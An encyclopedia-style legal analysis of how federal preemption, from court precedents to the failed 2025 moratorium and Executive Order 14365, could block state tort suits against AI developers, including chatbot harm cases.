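# Federal preemption of state AI law and AI tort liability

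## How a federal law can block a state tort suit

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which federal law prevails where the two conflict. Since May 2025, members of Congress and the White House have tried several times to use it against state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing laws that regulate AI, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. An executive order followed in December 2025, and further federal proposals came in 2026. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) presents the case for preemption, which is that one national policy would spare companies a "patchwork" of differing state rules. Opponents object that states would lose their traditional authority to protect their residents'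 health and safety.

Much of this dispute concerns statutes, but a federal law can also override the state rules under which an injured person can sue. Whether it does depends heavily on how Congress words it.

### Tort law and harm from AI

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Most of it is common law, which state courts made case by case, rather than statutes passed by a legislature. A negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, breached it and so caused the harm. Product liability law makes sellers liable for defective design, defective manufacture or missing warnings, sometimes without proof of carelessness.

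American suits over AI harm rest mainly on state tort law because little federal law covers them. Congress has enacted no general negligence law and has given people injured by an AI system no general right to sue its developer. Some of these suits reach federal court, usually because the parties come from different states, but the federal judge then applies a state's tort law.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, for example, Megan Garcia sued in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had downloaded Character.AI, a chatbot app, in April 2023, according to Legal Newsline. Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026) describes it as a product liability and negligence case. A design claim against a chatbot can argue that its human-like manners, long conversations and memory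 for personal details encourage users to form emotional bonds with it, a view Fortune (2026) attributes to some experts.

The case ended without a verdict. Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle it and four other cases, Duffy reported in CNN's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Judge Anne Conway dismissed the suit on January 7, 2026. The parties then had 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

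### Express and conflict preemption

In express preemption, Congress includes a clause in a federal law that identifies the state laws it displaces. Even without such a clause, a court can find conflict preemption if nobody could obey both laws at once or if the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. Either kind of preemption can defeat a claim that is valid under state law. The American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law, which Barney (2005) quotes, describes preemption as a federal question whose answer "nullifies otherwise operational state law".

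The company being sued raises preemption as a defense, and the judge in that private suit, state or federal, rules on it without any government official having to step in. The defense can come up early or late in the case. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a trial court granted the freight broker C.H. Robinson's request for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based only on the parties' written claims and answers. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the company pressed the defense after a jury had awarded the claimant more than $1 million, and the claimant lost the award.

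Claimants can invoke the presumption against preemption. Courts start by assuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' historic powers over health and safety unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the presumption as a cornerstone of preemption law. Frazier and Thierer note that lawyers have debated how far it helps when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting alone, thought that a court facing two plausible readings of such a clause should ordinarily choose the one that spares state law. In *Durnell* the majority read an express clause against the injured man without mentioning the presumption, so the presumption looks like weak protection for tort suits if Congress words an AI clause ambiguously.

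### Why the wording matters

Ginsburg wrote her dissent in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a Medtronic balloon catheter that ruptured in Charles Riegel's coronary artery while his doctor was inflating it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before sale. The federal medical device statute forbids states from keeping in effect any "requirement" for a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. New York had no special rule about catheters, and Riegel and his wife sued under ordinary negligence and product liability law. The Court held that the statute still blocked their claims.

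Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a tort judgment means the defendant broke a legal duty, and that a duty is a requirement. He concluded that a reference to a state's requirements "includes its common-law duties" unless Congress indicates otherwise. He added that juries deserve less deference here than state agencies, because a jury sees the patient a device hurt but not the patients it helped. Ginsburg replied that Congress had passed the statute in 1976 to protect patients after a run of dangerous devices, and had given them no federal remedy to replace the one the Court was taking away. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted her history but voted with Scalia because he thought the statute's text covered more than Congress had envisioned.

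The device clause blocks a state requirement only where there is a federal requirement to compare it with. FDA approval of the catheter created one, because the agency spends an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application of that type and then forbids the maker to change the design without permission. In an earlier case, a lighter review, which asks only whether a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one, was not enough to block a suit. States may also award damages for breaches of the federal rules themselves, in what lawyers call parallel claims. A similar clause for AI would therefore give developers little protection unless Congress or an agency also set federal requirements for AI.

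Different statutory wording had led to the opposite result in 2002. Jeanne Sprietsma died after she fell from a ski boat and its propeller struck her, and her husband sued the motor's maker, Mercury Marine, for selling it without a propeller guard. The federal boating statute barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety that was not identical to the federal one. The justices held unanimously that this phrase did not cover common-law claims. According to FindLaw's text of *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine*, the article "a" suggests something discrete, which the common law is not, and "law" should be read in light of the word "regulation" beside it. Congress had therefore "pre-empted only positive enactments", meaning statutes and regulations. A 2024 Texas opinion cited that statement in a negligence case about a railway crossing, according to Syfert's *Sprietsma v. Mercury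 Marine*, an index of later citations.

The boating statute also had a savings clause (a provision that preserves some state law), which preserved "liability at common law". Stevens, writing for the Court, saw no contradiction in Congress overriding state safety standards but keeping tort suits, since tort suits compensate victims and most regulations do not. As a fallback, Mercury Marine argued that the Coast Guard's 1990 decision not to require propeller guards, made after 18 months of study, blocked the suit. The Court answered that a decision not to regulate had left state law unchanged. By that reasoning, a federal agency would not protect developers from tort suits merely by declining to write AI safety rules.

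A federal law can block a tort suit even if it has a savings clause. Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord and sued Honda for not equipping it with an airbag. The savings clause in the federal car safety statute said that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court agreed that this clause excluded tort suits from the statute's express preemption provision, but Geier lost by five votes to four. The Department of Transportation had deliberately given manufacturers a choice among several restraint systems and a gradual timetable, starting with 10 percent of 1987 cars. The majority concluded that a tort duty to install airbags would have obstructed that plan, and that the savings clause did not prevent conflict preemption.

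The U.S. Supreme Court later limited the reach of *Geier*. In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011), which involved the same statute and a later version of the same safety standard, the Court let a suit over missing shoulder belts go ahead. A concurrence warned against an "overreading" of *Geier*, noting that both sides in that case had wanted "clear evidence of a conflict".

*Wyeth* shows how much can depend on such evidence. Diana Levine, a professional musician, developed gangrene after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's antinausea drug by a risky method, and doctors amputated her forearm. A Vermont jury found the label's warning inadequate and set damages at $7.4 million, before a reduction for an earlier settlement. Congress had not enacted an express preemption clause for prescription drugs, as it had for devices, so Wyeth had to argue conflict. It claimed that it could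 not have changed a label the FDA had approved. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because a regulation let manufacturers strengthen a warning on their own initiative, and there was no evidence that the FDA would have refused the change. Wyeth also cited a 2006 statement in which the FDA described suits like Levine's as a threat to its work. The Court gave that statement no deference. A regulation with the force of law can displace state law, but the FDA had only given its opinion that such suits were an obstacle, and it had done so without inviting public comment on the question and contrary to its own long-standing position.

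### Two rulings in 2026

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject twice in 2026. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. He argued that the label should have warned of cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without such a warning, and federal law forbids states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" its own. On June 25, 2026, the Court ruled against him 7–2. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called *Riegel* "dispositive".

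The decision extended that precedent in a way that affects parallel claims. Durnell had pointed out that federal law and Missouri law both demand adequate warnings. Kavanaugh thought this comparison was far too general because, once the agency has approved a specific label, that label is the federal requirement, and a jury may not ask for more. He also listed other federal statutes with similar clauses, so the effect goes beyond pesticides. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that federal law itself treats the agency's approval as evidence, not proof, that a label is lawful, and that the ruling left Durnell without a remedy. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains that federal law is generally a floor for pesticide regulation, since states may regulate more strictly than the agency does, but a ceiling for labels.

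Six weeks earlier, in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court had allowed an injured man's state tort claim to proceed. A truck struck Shawn Montgomery's vehicle at the side of an Illinois road, and he lost a leg. He sued the driver, the trucking company and C.H. Robinson, the broker that had arranged the shipment. His claim against the broker was that it had chosen a carrier with a poor safety rating. Federal law overrides state laws related to the prices, routes and services of trucking, but it does not override a state's "safety regulatory authority" over motor vehicles. All nine justices held that this exception covered the claim, because common-law duties of care are part of how a state regulates safety. Justice Kavanaugh found the case closer than the opinion suggested, since a phrase like "with respect to" motor vehicles can be read broadly or narrowly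 depending on its context.

Both decisions start from the idea that tort law regulates conduct. As a result, Durnell's claim fell under the federal ban, while Montgomery's fell under the exception. A bill that overrides state "requirements" for AI could therefore block negligence suits that nobody mentioned in debate, though a clause preserving a state's authority over safety could allow those suits.

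### What "generally applicable" means

Proposals to preempt state AI law often try to settle whether tort suits can proceed by including an exception for generally applicable laws. Negligence law, for example, applies to drivers and dentists as well as to software companies. Frazier and Thierer rely on this idea to argue that product defect law and common-law remedies would have survived the moratorium.

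The phrase "generally applicable" is imprecise. Charlie Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, finds it reasonably certain only that a generally applicable law does not single out AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act would probably not qualify, because it puts new duties on AI companies in particular.

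Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is harder to classify. It prohibits copying an artist's voice by any technological means, so its terms are neutral, but legislators clearly passed it because AI had become good at imitating singers. Whether a court calls the law general may depend on whether it looks at the text or the purpose. Bullock also raises the question of older laws that weren't aimed at AI but burden it more than other technologies. He found no precedent that helps much with these questions, and he expects different courts to reach different answers, perhaps over several years.

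*Riegel* gives claimants some reason to doubt that an exception for generally applicable laws would save their suits. An FDA regulation exempted some state "requirements of general applicability" from the device clause, including electrical codes, and the Riegels argued that it also covered tort duties. The FDA replied that a duty of care, unlike a fire code, directly regulates the device, including its design. Scalia found this explanation "less than compelling", since the same could be said of the exempted electrical codes, and he declined to adopt it. But he ruled against the Riegels because he saw nothing in the statute's text to suggest that federal law displaces only state rules specific to devices. An exception written into the statute would carry more weight than the FDA's regulation did, but a developer could still argue that a verdict requiring a particular chatbot safeguard is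 in effect a rule about AI.

### Three claims against an AI developer

An invented case makes the differences easier to follow. A company runs a chatbot and sells access to the model behind it. A 16-year-old talks with the chatbot every night for months; its replies encourage him to hurt himself, and he suffers lasting injuries. Separately, a criminal uses the same company's model to plan an attack that injures a passer-by who has never touched the product. The company faces three claims:

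- (a) The boy's family sues for negligence and defective design, because the chatbot had no safeguard for users in distress.
- (b) The family also sues under a state statute on chatbots, which obliges developers to interrupt conversations about self-harm and lets injured users claim damages.
- (c) The passer-by sues for negligence, on the theory that the company should have foreseen the crime and made the model harder to abuse.

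Because no federal statute blocks these claims, state law decides each one. The passer-by probably has the hardest task, since the injury came through third-party misuse, meaning that someone other than the developer used its model to break the law. Levine's jury held a drug company liable despite mistakes at the clinic, and Montgomery may sue a broker that never drove the truck. But in those cases the person in between was careless, and a deliberate crime gives a defendant a better argument that someone else caused the harm.

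If Congress passed a preemption clause that borrowed "a law or regulation" from the boating statute, it would most likely stop the family's claim under the chatbot statute but leave both negligence claims standing. If the clause instead borrowed "any requirement" from the device statute, it could stop all three claims wherever a federal standard for chatbots existed and the claims would require more than that standard. An exception for generally applicable laws would help the family with negligence and defective design but not with the chatbot statute. It should also help the passer-by, unless Congress addressed third-party misuse in a separate clause.

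## The ten-year moratorium of 2025 and its defeat in the Senate

Congress first tried to preempt state AI law through a budget bill. In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee drafted a clause barring states, cities and counties from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The committee placed the clause beside $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule, however, excludes provisions from reconciliation bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, therefore defended the moratorium as "a necessary term and condition" of the spending, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI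 regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called it a "giveaway to big tech" and tried and failed to remove the clause.

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, after two changes to the clause. The ban now covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce". States could keep enforcing any provision to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the changes followed consultation with consumer protection groups.

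The exemption for criminal law did little for people seeking compensation. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, explained in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that prosecutors could still charge people who spread sexually explicit deepfakes, but victims could no longer sue under state laws written for AI-generated images. She added that political candidates in Montana would lose a similar right to damages over election deepfakes.

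### The rule of construction

Those are AI-specific laws, and few people doubted that the moratorium would suspend them. The fate of ordinary tort suits depended on a "rule of construction", which told courts what the ban did not cover. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the version the House passed. Apart from the criminal exemption, it protected a state law that met these conditions:

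- The law's primary purpose and effect is to help AI into use, for instance by removing legal obstacles or streamlining permits.
- The law places no substantive requirement on AI. "Civil liability" counts as one, along with rules on matters such as design, performance and taxes. A requirement is acceptable if it comes from federal law, or if a generally applicable law imposes it "in the same manner" on non-AI systems "that provide comparable functions".
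- Any fee or bond is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

Because a negligence suit seeks to impose civil liability, it satisfies the second condition only if negligence law is generally applicable and treats AI as it treats comparable technology.

Another difficulty was that the word "and" joined the conditions. Read literally, a state law had to meet all of them, which would exclude negligence law because its primary purpose is not to promote AI. Frazier and Thierer instead list the conditions as separate exceptions. Their reading is more sensible, since the literal one would leave the exception for generally applicable laws with almost nothing to protect. But a developer defending a suit could have argued for the literal reading.

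### Would tort suits have survived?

Opponents of the moratorium thought it would end all tort suits over AI. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee paper, made this case, although the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, supported the moratorium. The paper predicts that the clause "would block wrongful death cases", including suits over pedestrians killed by self-driving cars and patients misdiagnosed by medical software. It argues that the Supreme Court has treated common law and product liability claims as forms of regulation, and that the exception for generally applicable laws would not save these suits. AI usually replaces a person, so there may be no comparable machine, and the bill defined AI so broadly that most comparable software would itself count as AI.

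Frazier and Thierer concluded the opposite, that product defect law and common-law remedies would remain, because they thought the ban was aimed at laws that single out AI, including those that impose civil liability specifically on AI systems. But they acknowledged that the bill never defined "regulating", and that a key question was whether the word covered general laws with an incidental effect on AI. Obernolte gave a similar assurance about consumer protection laws at a House hearing, saying that where these do not target AI "the states will be free to do that". DLA Piper's lawyers thought the moratorium's effect on private litigation still needed clarifying.

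Each side has some support in the Supreme Court's cases. *Riegel* supports the opponents' view that a tort duty regulates the defendant, and so does *Montgomery*, which the Court decided a year after this debate. But the moratorium banned enforcement of "any law or regulation", and in *Sprietsma* the Court read a very similar phrase in the boating statute to cover only statutes and regulations. If the same reading applied here, the ban would not have covered the common law, and claimants would not have needed an exception.

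A developer could have answered that the boating statute had a savings clause for common-law liability while the moratorium had none, and that the moratorium's rule of construction named civil liability among the burdens states could not place on AI. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes the words "civil liability" as a sign of what the sponsors wanted to preempt. But he applies the point to a Utah statute that creates liability for AI-related consumer protection violations, and an AI-specific statute is easier to preempt than the law of negligence.

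The opponents overstated their claim that the exception was empty, because courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress wrote an exception that could never apply. A judge could avoid that result by asking whether negligence law would treat a non-AI product doing the same job in the same way, and it normally would. Claimants faced a greater danger if a judge described the "requirement" narrowly. Reasonable care applies to everyone, but a duty to interrupt conversations about self-harm may in practice apply only to chatbots. In *Durnell*, also decided after the moratorium had failed, the Court rejected a comparison of state and federal duties as too general, and a developer could have used that reasoning.

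Frazier and Thierer therefore have the better reading for ordinary negligence and product liability claims, but claimants could not have counted on it. Unlike the device clause in *Riegel*, the moratorium did not require a federal standard to displace state law. If the opponents had been right, many injured people would have lost their state claims and gained no federal protection.

### The Senate's broadband condition

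Cruz's committee published its own version on June 5. To satisfy the Byrd Rule, the committee made the ban a condition for receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion federal fund for internet connections. Route Fifty's *Senate reconciliation bill text tweaks state AI regulation ban* (2025) described the change as taking funding away from states that wanted to regulate AI. The new version kept the ten-year period and the exception for generally applicable laws, but Haykel notes that it dropped the exemption for criminal penalties.

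Marx (2025) reported on June 23, in *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium*, that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, had accepted this approach. Two days later the committee released a text that renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and added $500 million to the program. Cruz said that only states seeking a share of the new money would have to comply. Cantwell disagreed. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she calculated that the new money equaled just 1.2 percent of the program and argued that the wording put the other billions at risk as well. The Center for American Progress (2025) noted in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* that a further draft on June 27 met most of these objections.

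Under this design, an injured person's right to sue could have depended on whether the state had accepted a broadband grant. Developers also might not have had to wait for the Commerce Department to act against a state. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that private companies could probably enforce the ban themselves. They noted that courts have let private parties sue to stop states from enforcing laws preempted by the Airline Deregulation Act, which uses similar language.

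### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected to the moratorium since May, largely because it threatened her state's ELVIS Act on imitations of artists' voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on new wording, which appears in the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*. The new wording shortened the ban to five years and applied it only to states that took part of the new $500 million. It also changed an "and" to "or" in the rule of construction, so a state law no longer had to promote AI to be exempt from the ban.

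The most important change for tort law was to the exception for generally applicable laws. A list of examples replaced the "same manner" comparison. The list included laws on child online safety, laws on a person's voice or likeness, and "a body of common law". These laws could apply to AI only if they did so "without undue or disproportionate burden" and reasonably served their own broader purposes.

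No earlier version had mentioned common law, and adding it made it much harder to argue that Congress intended to abolish negligence suits. But the text gave common law as an example of a generally applicable "law or regulation", which weakened the argument from *Sprietsma* that this phrase excludes common law. A claimant would therefore have had to rely on the exception, which was subject to the burden test.

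In *The AI Moratorium*, a second commentary with that main title, Arnold and Bullock (2025) called the test unclear and expected it to cause extensive litigation. The placement of a comma suggested to them that the test applied to every law on the list, and they thought the ELVIS Act would probably fail it because AI companies would bear nearly all of the Act's burden. They were less worried about common law than about statutes because they considered it unlikely that "an inherently general body of law" would burden AI disproportionately.

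That reasoning works better for "disproportionate" than for "undue". A company ordered to pay a very large sum could call the burden undue even if a carmaker would have owed as much. But the text referred to the burden of a *body* of common law, which suggests that a court should look at negligence law as a whole and not at one verdict. Opponents feared the looser reading. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) warned senators that the vague standard would help technology companies challenge state laws in court, "including ongoing litigation". Cantwell said that the deal gave AI and social media "a brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

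### The three claims under the two texts

The hypothetical company described earlier faces different risks under the House text and the compromise. Under the compromise, all three claims would have gone ahead unchanged in any state that declined the new money. The answers below assume the state accepted it.

**(a) The family's negligence and design claims** would probably have survived the House text, because the same law applies to toys, cars and conventional software. The family could still have lost if the judge defined the requirement as a specific chatbot safeguard and found no comparable non-AI system subject to it. The compromise would have strengthened the family's position somewhat, because it named common law. The company's best remaining argument would have been that monitoring every conversation for signs of distress was an undue burden.

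**(b) The family's claim under the chatbot statute.** The House text would have blocked this claim, since the statute singles out AI and creates civil liability. If breaking the statute were also a crime, the state could have prosecuted the company, but it is doubtful whether the family could have collected damages. The compromise would have let the family argue that the statute was a child online safety law. But a statute written only for chatbots would still have had to pass the burden test, and on Arnold and Bullock's reading it would probably have failed.

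**(c) The passer-by's negligence claim.** Neither text had a clause on third-party misuse, so this claim would have depended on the same exceptions as the family's negligence claim. It was more vulnerable to preemption because courts do not routinely hold software companies liable for strangers' crimes. A court that created such a duty for AI developers alone would have had trouble showing that it treated other systems "in the same manner", or that the burden was proportionate. If the court had instead applied a settled rule about foreseeable crime, the claim might well have survived both texts.

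People whose claims the moratorium blocked might still have been unable to sue after it expired. DLA Piper noted that the House text left unclear whether states could later act on violations from the ten-year period, and the usual deadlines for injury suits are much shorter than ten years.

### What state officials objected to

Opposition from the states came from both parties and mostly concerned the states' power to make rules. Forty state attorneys general complained that the bill suspended state laws without offering a regulatory scheme to replace them, "leaving Americans entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI" (quoted in *Ten Years of Total Immunity*). Their objection to the lack of safeguards would cover injured people, but it does not mention compensation.

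State legislators sent a joint letter in early June. MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* reports more than 260 signers, while the Transparency Coalition counts 520, almost evenly divided between Republicans and Democrats. The coalition describes the letter as a defense of the states' role in governing AI and does not mention the right to sue.

Seventeen Republican governors (2025) wrote to congressional leaders on June 27. They praised the rest of the budget bill but refused to support a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". They cited statutes such as Utah's requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI and Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people. They did not discuss lawsuits or compensation.

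Megan Garcia, whose suit against Character.AI was then pending, addressed liability more directly. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that she told lawmakers the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". The moratorium's wording made her fear reasonable, but design claims like hers were among those most likely to survive it.

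### The vote of July 1

The compromise lasted about a day. Blackburn at first welcomed it, saying she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to PYMNTS. On the night of Monday, June 30, she abandoned it, citing "problems with the language", and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the whole provision. Cruz said President Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement" and that it could have "passed easily" with her support. He blamed outside interests for its failure and withdrew the compromise.

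The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on July 1, during an overnight session on the budget bill, and removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the broader bill, voted to keep it. Cruz voted for removal, so the count is weak evidence of how many senators opposed preemption in principle. Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media said that just hours earlier "it looked like the moratorium might have survived". The vote did not settle the argument about tort suits, because senators were deciding only whether to keep the provision, and no court ever interpreted it.

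Trump signed the budget law on July 4 without the moratorium. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee that had drafted the moratorium, said his side would keep working toward preemption, Inside Privacy reported.

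## The industry campaign and the executive order of December 2025

Two months before the House committee drafted its moratorium, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked the White House for federal preemption in response to a public request for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. In the March 13, 2025 submission, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, cited 781 AI bills that state lawmakers had introduced that year and warned that a patchwork of rules could cause America to lose its lead. He proposed that AI companies get relief from state rules in return for voluntarily giving the federal government information about their models' risks and capabilities.

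### What OpenAI asked for

A company exempt from every state AI statute could still owe damages for negligence, so relief from AI-specific laws and relief from liability are separate requests. OpenAI's submission combined the two. Lehane asked for "liability protections including preemption" from state regulations on the security of frontier models, the most advanced ones. His only example was California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, which suggests that he had such statutes in mind. But the word "including" implies that preemption was only part of the protection he wanted, and he also complained of the uncertainty that "some state-based liability regimes" create. The passage mentions neither negligence nor product liability, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to end ordinary tort suits.

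OpenAI sought relief from liability much more plainly in April 2026, when it backed Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, had introduced in February (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, 2026). The bill concerns catastrophes, which it defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or about $1 billion in property damage. A frontier developer that published a safety plan would not be liable for a catastrophe unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) notes that this protection extends to cases where AI helps someone create or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that the bill provides no way to enforce the safety plan.

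OpenAI defended the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Its rival Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and supported another Illinois bill, which would make developers liable if their models seriously harmed children. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that OpenAI's side was offering a very weak requirement in exchange for near-total protection. His criticism is fair for negligence claims, because a victim of a mass attack could no longer win by proving that the developer had been careless. Experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

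Senate Bill 3444 doesn't involve preemption, since a state may limit its own tort law. It also wouldn't affect any of the three claims in the earlier hypothetical case, because an injury to a single teenager or passer-by falls far below the bill's threshold.

OpenAI told Munis that it would keep working with states while there was no federal law, and that it hoped their laws would "inform a national framework". In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (September 2026), Stan reported that OpenAI's top strategist calls this state-by-state route "reverse federalism", and that the company's president helps fund a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, which is campaigning for preemption of state AI laws. The donations show support for relief from AI-specific laws, but they don't show that the donors also want to end tort suits.

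### What Andreessen Horowitz asked for

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) presents itself as an advocate for startups, which it calls "Little Tech". It mainly asks for relief from state laws on how companies build AI. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* argues that a small company can't spare engineers to adapt its product to each state's rules, and that Congress should therefore write the laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of models. States would police harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud and civil rights violations. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* defends this division on constitutional grounds.

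In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a16z writes that AI "should not serve as a liability shield" and asks Congress to confirm that states may still "adjudicate tort claims". Its only other request on liability is that judges in negligence cases consider a company's good-faith safeguards, measured against the best practices for its industry and size. Courts already consider industry custom, but adjusting the standard to a company's size would go further and make it harder for someone injured by a startup's chatbot to win.

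These two positions are hard to combine. The firm's examples of people who should not escape liability are a fraudster who uses AI and an employer whose AI tool discriminates, neither of whom built the model. A family that sues over a chatbot's defective design asks a state court to judge what a16z wants Congress to regulate. A savings clause for tort claims would help the family but, as *Geier* showed, might not be enough if it came with federal design standards.

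### The defense bill

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, when House Republican leaders sought to add a pause on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. They did not find enough support, and Congress passed the bill in December without the pause.

State officials of both parties had again objected. A bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general told Congress that they would fight any blanket preemption of their authority to regulate AI. Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative from South Carolina, wrote a letter opposing efforts to curtail state AI laws, and nearly 300 state lawmakers signed it, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that he would go ahead with his own consumer protections for AI and that "we have a right to do this."

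### Executive Order 14365, section by section

President Trump then acted without Congress, announcing on social media that he would sign a "ONE RULE" executive order. The National Law Review promptly pointed to a footnote in OpenAI's submission, where Lehane had written that preempting state laws "will require an act of Congress".

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order (Federal Register, 2025) begins with the complaint that companies face 50 different regulatory regimes. Section 2 commits the government to a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI", and later sections assign tasks to federal agencies.

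In Section 3 of the order, Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The Justice Department set it up on January 9, 2026. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the department was the only one to meet its deadline.

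Section 4 of the order required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws that conflict with the order's policy by March 11. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel disclosures that violate the Constitution. Jung found that the department still hadn't published the list by June 22.

Section 5 of the order used the same broadband fund as the Senate's version of the moratorium. States on the Commerce list would lose access to "non-deployment" money, which is what remained after paying for internet connections. S&P Global estimated that the connections would cost roughly $21 billion, so the condition applied to about half of the program's money. The notice setting out this condition was also due by March 11, and Commerce hadn't issued it by June 22 either.

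Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants, such as a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it received the money. Such a promise would bind the state's own officials, but it would not obviously stop a private person from suing, even under an AI-specific statute.

Section 6 of the order directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC had to begin within 90 days of the publication of Commerce's list, so the delay at Commerce also delayed the FCC.

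Section 7 of the executive order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until March 11 to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs. The FTC missed that date but issued a proposal in July.

Section 8 of the order directed two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. Trump ruled out proposals to preempt otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, on a state's own purchase and use of AI, and on computing infrastructure and data centers, apart from general permitting reforms. He left room to exempt "other topics" but did not list tort law. The White House released its recommendations on March 20, 2026, as the law firm Proskauer reported.

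These exemptions are narrower than some lawyers suggested. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) says the order explicitly excludes child safety from "federal preemption efforts". But the exclusion appears only in Section 8, where it limits what the advisers could recommend to Congress. Section 3 has no exception for child safety, so the task force could still challenge a state's child safety law in court.

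### Why the order does not end a tort suit

The December 2025 executive order tells agencies to file lawsuits, write reports and propose legislation. Preemption normally requires a federal statute or a binding regulation that Congress has authorized, and the order is neither. ZwillGen therefore advised that state AI laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) overstates the order's effect by introducing it as "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of state AI rules.

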